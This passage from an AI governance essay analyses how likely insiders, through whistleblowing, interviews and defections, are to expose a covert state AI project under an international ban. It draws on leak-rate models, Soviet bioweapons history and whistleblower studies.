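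The comparison with uranium is weakest on that last condition. The amount of plutonium in a bomb depends on physics and changes little, but the computing needed for a given AI capability keeps falling, perhaps threefold each year. The IAEA treats eight kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for one bomb. If that amount fell at the same rate, it would be about 300 grams after three years and 11 grams after six, and an inspection system that worked at first would soon have to detect much smaller quantities.

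A few chips can also do as much computation as many if they run for longer. Sixteen H100s could reach the Scher draft's cap in about four years, whereas a piece of plutonium that is too small will never explode. Inspectors can distinguish weapon-grade uranium from ordinary reactor fuel by measuring it, but a chip looks the same whether it is training a forbidden model or serving customers. And once training ends, the model no longer depends on the chips that trained it, so a government could hand over the whole cluster to inspectors and keep a copy of the weights.

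For a few years, governments could enforce a cap on very large training runs by tracking chips, much as they track fissile material. Inspectors could use interviews in the traditional way, asking staff about missing chips or an unexplained electricity bill. The ban on research is closer to the biological convention, because the skills and equipment have many legitimate uses, the important experiments may be small, and a successful method can spread from a single copy. A verifier would often have only people's accounts as evidence, and governments have never relied on interviews to that extent in a weapons treaty.

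## What models of detection say about pool size and team size

There is no record of how often people-based verification catches a violator, but a simple formula can at least show what success would take. If n people work on a secret project for t years, and each has a chance q of revealing it in any given year, the chance that at least one of them does so is

P = 1 − (1 − q)^(nt)

If q is 0.1 per cent and the project lasts three years, the chance of exposure is about 4 per cent for a team of 15, 36 per cent for 150 and 99 per cent for 1,500. Baker and colleagues counted 287 contributors in OpenAI's report on GPT-4, including 85 core contributors. Under the same assumptions, the chance of exposure would be 58 per cent for a secret project with 287 staff and 23 per cent for one with 85.

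The size of the expert pool can change q, although it doesn't appear in the formula. A government with many experts to choose from can pick the ones it trusts most, which lowers q. A verifier with a short list can offer each person on it a safe way to report, which may raise q.

### A rate from the Soviet programme

Nobody knows the value of q for AI researchers, but the Soviet biological weapons programme offers a rough estimate. About 9,000 scientists and engineers worked at Biopreparat for some 15 years before Vladimir Pasechnik's defection revealed the scale of the work. One decisive defection in 135,000 person-years puts q at about 0.00074 per cent. At that rate, a team of 150 could work for more than 600 years before exposure became more likely than not.

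However, the 9,000 include many people who may not have known what the work was for, and they could hardly have revealed it. At the Vector institute, about one employee in 140 was cleared to know. If the same proportion applied to all 40,000 people at Biopreparat, about 290 of them knew, and q was about 0.023 per cent, roughly 30 times higher than the rate based on all 9,000. The true rate is probably between the two, because some scientists without the clearance must have guessed.

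| People who could reveal the project | Chance of exposure in three years if q = 0.1% | With the Soviet rate for cleared staff | With the Soviet rate for all scientists |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 4% | 1% | 0.03% |
| 150 | 36% | 10% | 0.3% |
| 1,500 | 99% | 65% | 3% |

Both Soviet rates depend on a single event, so the true rates could easily have been several times higher or as little as a fortieth of the estimates. They also reflect how few of Pasechnik's colleagues had a chance to defect. Researchers who can travel freely and talk to journalists would presumably have a higher q.

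The rate also depends on how much a person has to reveal. The Manhattan Project had 1,500 or more leaks, which is at least one for every 250 person-years, or 0.4 per cent a year, even if its workforce had stayed at its peak for three years. Most of these leaks were careless talk, and some didn't come from staff at all, so they are a poor guide to how often people expose a secret completely. But a verifier who could follow up careless talk with an inspection would have a far better chance of detecting a violation than one who had to wait for a defector.

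### Grimes's model of conspiracies

In the best-known attempt to measure q, *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, Grimes (2016) estimated how long hoaxes alleged by conspiracy theorists, such as a faked moon landing, could have stayed secret. He estimated the leak rate from three real American cases, assuming that each had at least a 50% chance of exposure by the time it came to light.

The cases were the National Security Agency's PRISM surveillance programme (up to 30,000 people and six years), the Tuskegee study, which left men with syphilis untreated (6,700 people and 25 years), and faulty forensic work at the FBI (500 people and six years). The first two gave a yearly leak rate of about 0.0004 per cent per person, and the third gave 0.025 per cent. Grimes used the lowest rate to favour the conspirators, and still found that a group had to stay below about 2,500 people to keep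 its risk of exposure under 5 per cent over five years, and below about 1,250 over ten.

Grimes presented this as evidence that large conspiracies fail, but it is much less encouraging for someone trying to find a small one. A covert AI project with 150 staff would take about 84 years to reach a 5 per cent risk of exposure at his lowest leak rate, and less than 18 months at his highest.

Robbins (2017), in *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up*, objects that the headcounts are guesses. The PRISM figure covers the agency's entire workforce, but perhaps only hundreds of people, or even tens, knew about the programme. Grimes accepted that he was probably counting too many people. He did so deliberately, because a larger group makes each member look better at keeping secrets. If he had counted only the 28 agents who did the FBI's hair analysis, the rate would have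 been about 0.4 per cent, a thousand times his lowest figure. The two Soviet rates also differ because of who was counted.

Robbins also points out that none of the three groups was small and that the sample includes no secrets that were kept. Leaving out kept secrets makes leaks look more common than they are, while counting people who knew nothing makes them look rarer. Grimes thought the second error was probably larger, but three cases are too few to show whether he was right. In a discussion on the journal's website, which nmrqip (2016) started with *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section*, the editor who had handled the paper replied that three estimates were better than none.

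The flaw in that title concerned groups that shrink as members die. For these groups, Grimes's equations allowed the chance that a secret had already been exposed to fall over time, which is impossible. *Correction* (Grimes, 2016) fixed this without changing the results for groups of constant size. *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* (Grimes, 2021) extended the model to groups that grow, which is closer to how a covert project would develop. A project that grows steadily from nobody to 150 people over three years accumulates 225 person-years. With q at 0.1 per cent, its chance of exposure is 20 per cent, compared with 36 per cent for a project that starts with all 150.

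Grimes's equation also caps expected leaks at one a year, however many people are involved, so the chance of exposure within three years can't go above 95 per cent. This is why he gets similar times to exposure, between 3.1 and 3.7 years, for supposed conspiracies of 405,000 people and of more than 700,000. The cap matters only for very large groups, and for a team of 150 his equation and the simple formula give almost the same result.

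### Compartments and shared loyalty

All these calculations assume that people decide independently and that their chance of talking stays the same. *Suspicious conspiracy theories* discusses an argument by the philosopher Charles Pigden which suggests that q would depend on what a person risks and gains by defecting. These are often similar for everyone on a project, because the same government hires, pays and threatens them all.

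Suppose there is an even chance that every member of a team is completely loyal, and that otherwise each member has a 0.2 per cent chance of talking each year. The average is still 0.1 per cent. Over three years, a team of 15 has a 4 per cent chance of exposure, just as before. But the chance falls from 36 to 30 per cent for 150 people, and from 99 to 50 per cent for 1,500. Adding more people can't raise it above 50 per cent, because half the time nobody on the team would ever talk. Shared loyalty therefore reduces the estimated chance of exposure most for large projects, where the model had seemed most reassuring.

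Compartmentalizing a project reduces n, since only people who understand what they are seeing can reveal it. This might be harder to do in an AI project than it was in Biopreparat. Researchers who train a large model know roughly how large it is, though they may believe their government has declared the work. Luan also points out that everyone working on a model changes the same parameters, which suggests that a small team would have trouble keeping its members ignorant of one another's work.

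### Interviewing thousands of innocent people

The size of the pool matters more directly when a verifier has to screen it. Any interview or check of records will make some innocent people look suspicious. With a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, interviewing 5,000 people, roughly the technical staff of the leading companies in 2025, would produce 50 false alarms. Interviewing 50,000 people, which fits Scher's "tens of thousands", would produce 500. A pool of 5 million, which would include anyone with a basic technical knowledge of AI, would produce 50,000.

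The table shows how many of the alarms raised by interviews would be genuine if the pool included the staff of a covert project and the interviews exposed half of them.

| People interviewed | False alarms | Genuine share of alarms, 150 project staff | Genuine share of alarms, 15 project staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 50 | 61% | 13% |
| 50,000 | 500 | 13% | 1.5% |
| 5 million | 50,000 | 0.15% | 0.015% |

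In the smallest pool, 150 project staff would cause so many extra alarms that the verifier would notice something was wrong before investigating anyone, but in the largest, the 75 extra alarms would be indistinguishable from random variation. A second test with the same error rate could in principle reduce 500 false alarms to five. That would require its mistakes to be independent of the first test's, but a person who seems evasive in one interview will probably seem evasive in the next.

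The assumption that interviews would expose half of the project's members is also optimistic. The government could keep members away from inspectors, and then every alarm would be false. The verifier would have to pay more attention to who was missing, which requires a fairly complete list of experts.

Following up alarms takes a lot of work. Fifty false alarms could use up the Scher draft's yearly allowance of twenty challenge inspections in the country where most of the experts live. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) reports that the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) received about 24,980 tips in the 2024 financial year and paid awards to 47 whistleblowers, or one for every 530 tips. Many of the other tips may have been true but too minor for an award, or part of a case that was still open. The office that sorts the tips has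 only 30 to 50 employees, so each handles at least 500 a year.

Beri and Baker add that false reports do little harm as long as the office rejects them. But if the office often punished innocent companies, they would have less reason to obey the law. A government repeatedly accused because of false alarms might likewise decide that it gained little by complying. *Espionage in Our AI Future* argues that AI will fill the world with disinformation and noise, and that this makes human sources more important. That disinformation could also give a verifier many more false tips to check.

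### What makes insiders speak

Beri and Baker studied 30 whistleblowers, chosen at random from published lists of notable cases, to find ways to encourage genuine reports. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and come from 15 industries. At least 90 per cent of the whistleblowers worked for the organisation they exposed, and about four-fifths of those were mid-level employees or executives. At least 87 per cent acted partly for moral reasons, a third had a grudge, and 27 per cent had some financial motive.

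At least two-thirds made their first report within a year of discovering the wrongdoing. This suggests that q may be highest soon after someone learns the secret and fall later, because those who were going to object have already done so. If so, a project that keeps recruiting is more likely to be detected than one that keeps the same staff, even if both total the same number of person-years.

Half of the whistleblowers first reported inside their own organisation. In a company, that may only delay exposure, and at least 83 per cent eventually reported outside it. In a secret state project, the first report might go to the security service, and the whistleblower might be unable to make a second. A safe channel would therefore help most if researchers knew about it before they joined such a project.

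Moral motives could work for or against a verifier. An engineer who thinks superintelligence could kill everyone has a very strong reason to report a secret attempt to build it, but one who thinks a rival country is already cheating may feel a duty to stay silent, as many Soviet biologists apparently did. Scher suggests that national leaders should publicly call secret AI development a serious offence even when a superior has ordered it. Such an announcement would at least make it harder for a project's managers to present silence as patriotism. There is a precedent from 1973, when the CIA's director ordered all employees to report activities outside the agency's charter.

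Fear is the clearest obstacle. Between 57 and 67 per cent of the whistleblowers suffered retaliation, and at least 13 per cent received death threats. At least 40 per cent doubted that anyone would act on their report. Beri and Baker therefore recommend protection, anonymous channels and large rewards, and cite experiments in which money made people more willing to report. A treaty agency could hardly rely on fines to fund the rewards, as the SEC does, so other members would probably have to pay for them.

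The study can't supply a value for q, because it includes only people who spoke out and became well known. Beri and Baker acknowledge this and tried to learn what they could about colleagues who had stayed silent. Nearly three-quarters of the cases are American, and most involve organisations with more than 10,000 employees, which are very different from a team of 15 in an authoritarian state. More encouragingly, a fifth of the cases come from intelligence, where staff are practised at keeping secrets.

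AI staff have already spoken out in public. In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which asked companies not to punish people who raised concerns about risk. A month later, news broke that whistleblowers had complained to the SEC about OpenAI's confidentiality agreements. *Whistleblower protections for AI employees* (Wilson, Gibson and colleagues, 2025) found that AI employees still had no dedicated legal protection and had to rely on a patchwork of state laws. In September 2025, California passed a law to protect some of them.

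In at least one apparent case from China, an anonymous writer who claimed to work on Huawei's Pangu models accused colleagues online in July 2025 of passing off models based on competitors' work as Huawei's own. Huawei denied copying. The episode suggests that Chinese AI staff will sometimes take risks to expose what they see as dishonesty. But revealing a secret state project would be far more dangerous than making an accusation that concerns a company's reputation, and there is no well-known example of a Chinese AI researcher doing so.

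A legal ban could also raise the risk of exposure by making more experts refuse to join a covert project. Scher informally guesses that a ban would cut frontier research effort to between 1 and 10 per cent of its former level. If so, perhaps only one expert in ten would agree to join. To hire 150 people, a government that asked experts at random would have to approach 1,500, and the 1,350 who refused would know that someone was recruiting. If each of the 1,500 had a 0.1 per cent chance per year of reporting this, the chance of exposure over three years would rise from 36 to 99 per cent. A careful government would approach its most trusted people first and tell them little until they agreed, so the real effect would be smaller. Scher also proposes sting operations, in which officials pose as recruiters for a secret project. Researchers who knew about these might report a genuine offer because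 they suspected a trap.

For a team of 15, q would have to be about 1.5 per cent to give an even chance of exposure within three years. That is 15 times the illustrative rate and more than 60 times the higher Soviet rate. For a team of 150, 0.15 per cent would be enough. Rewards and safe channels could plausibly raise q that far for the larger team, but they seem unlikely to raise it enough for the smaller one.

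### How much weight verification researchers give to people

Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification, three of which rely on people: whistleblower programmes, interviews and national intelligence. They argue that a full version of any layer could verify compliance by itself, at least for projects that use thousands of chips for months. But they call the effectiveness of all three people-based layers unclear, and say that for whistleblowing it depends on how many accomplices there are (n in the formula) and how loyal they are (q).

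Baker and colleagues think people can also help protect the technical layers, since anyone who helped to defeat a monitoring device might talk. Someone with experience in hardware manufacturing told them that many people in a company would normally know about a change to the design of an existing chip. This use of people looks more reliable than a general search for secret projects, because the verifier already knows where to ask.

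Harack and colleagues are more cautious because they think the main weakness of whistleblower schemes is that a state can select, isolate and threaten its employees. In the formula, isolating staff lowers n, and selecting and threatening them lowers q, so a determined government could reduce both at once.

Scher thinks whistleblowers and intelligence gathering would probably be the most effective ways to find covert projects, but he prefers automated monitoring for declared organisations. This ranking doesn't imply that the best methods are good enough, and he remains unsure how easily governments could verify a ban on research.

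The AI Futures Project relies mainly on tracking chips, but its estimates of hidden Chinese compute give some idea of what people would have to find. Its 80 per cent interval is 0.1 to 1.4 per cent of the world's AI compute. The median is 1.5 million H100-equivalents, without accounting for the chance that a covert project is detected later. In one branch of the group's scenario, the covert project has only about 500,000 H100-equivalents, out of roughly 200 million worldwide at the start of 2029. The group acknowledges that its members had different intuitions about covert projects and that it is still very uncertain. The estimates also assume that the United States carries out the group's policies well, and the group's *AI 2040* is a recommendation, not a forecast.

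Researchers disagree about whether to develop better lie detectors. The AI Futures Project wants to speed up their development, provided it is open enough that no single government or company can control the technology. Scher suggests that governments sponsor research into them. Baker and colleagues agree that reliable lie detection would strengthen interviews, but they don't recommend developing it because governments could abuse it. The technology is tempting because it could make large-scale screening practical. If the false-alarm rate fell from 1 per cent to 0.01 per cent, interviewing 50,000 people would produce five false alarms instead of 500, and a verifier could investigate every one.

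Tracking chips could also give people more time to reveal a covert project. *Introducing Plan A* reports the AI Futures Project's estimate that a project with 1.5 per cent of the world's compute would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. With q at 0.1 per cent, a team of 150 has a 78 per cent chance of exposure in ten years, about twice its chance in three years. The ten-year chance is about 30 per cent at the higher Soviet rate and only 1 per cent at the lower one. The extra time helps much less against a project to reproduce an existing model, because that may take only months.

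These calculations also assume that the project needs the same number of people for ten years, which automation makes doubtful. Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, describe a similar problem with a simple index, a state's ability to hide a weapons programme minus others' ability to find it. They assume that AI steadily improves hiding, partly by replacing skilled staff, while detection improves in jumps after a crisis, as nuclear inspections did after Iraq. The starting values, 20 for hiding and 50 for detection, are also assumptions, and the model isn't meant to predict anything. If detection of AI projects improved just as slowly, automation could make them much harder to expose in the meantime. Cutting the team from 150 people to 15 would lower its chance of exposure over ten years from 78 to 14 per cent, even if each person remained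 just as likely to talk.
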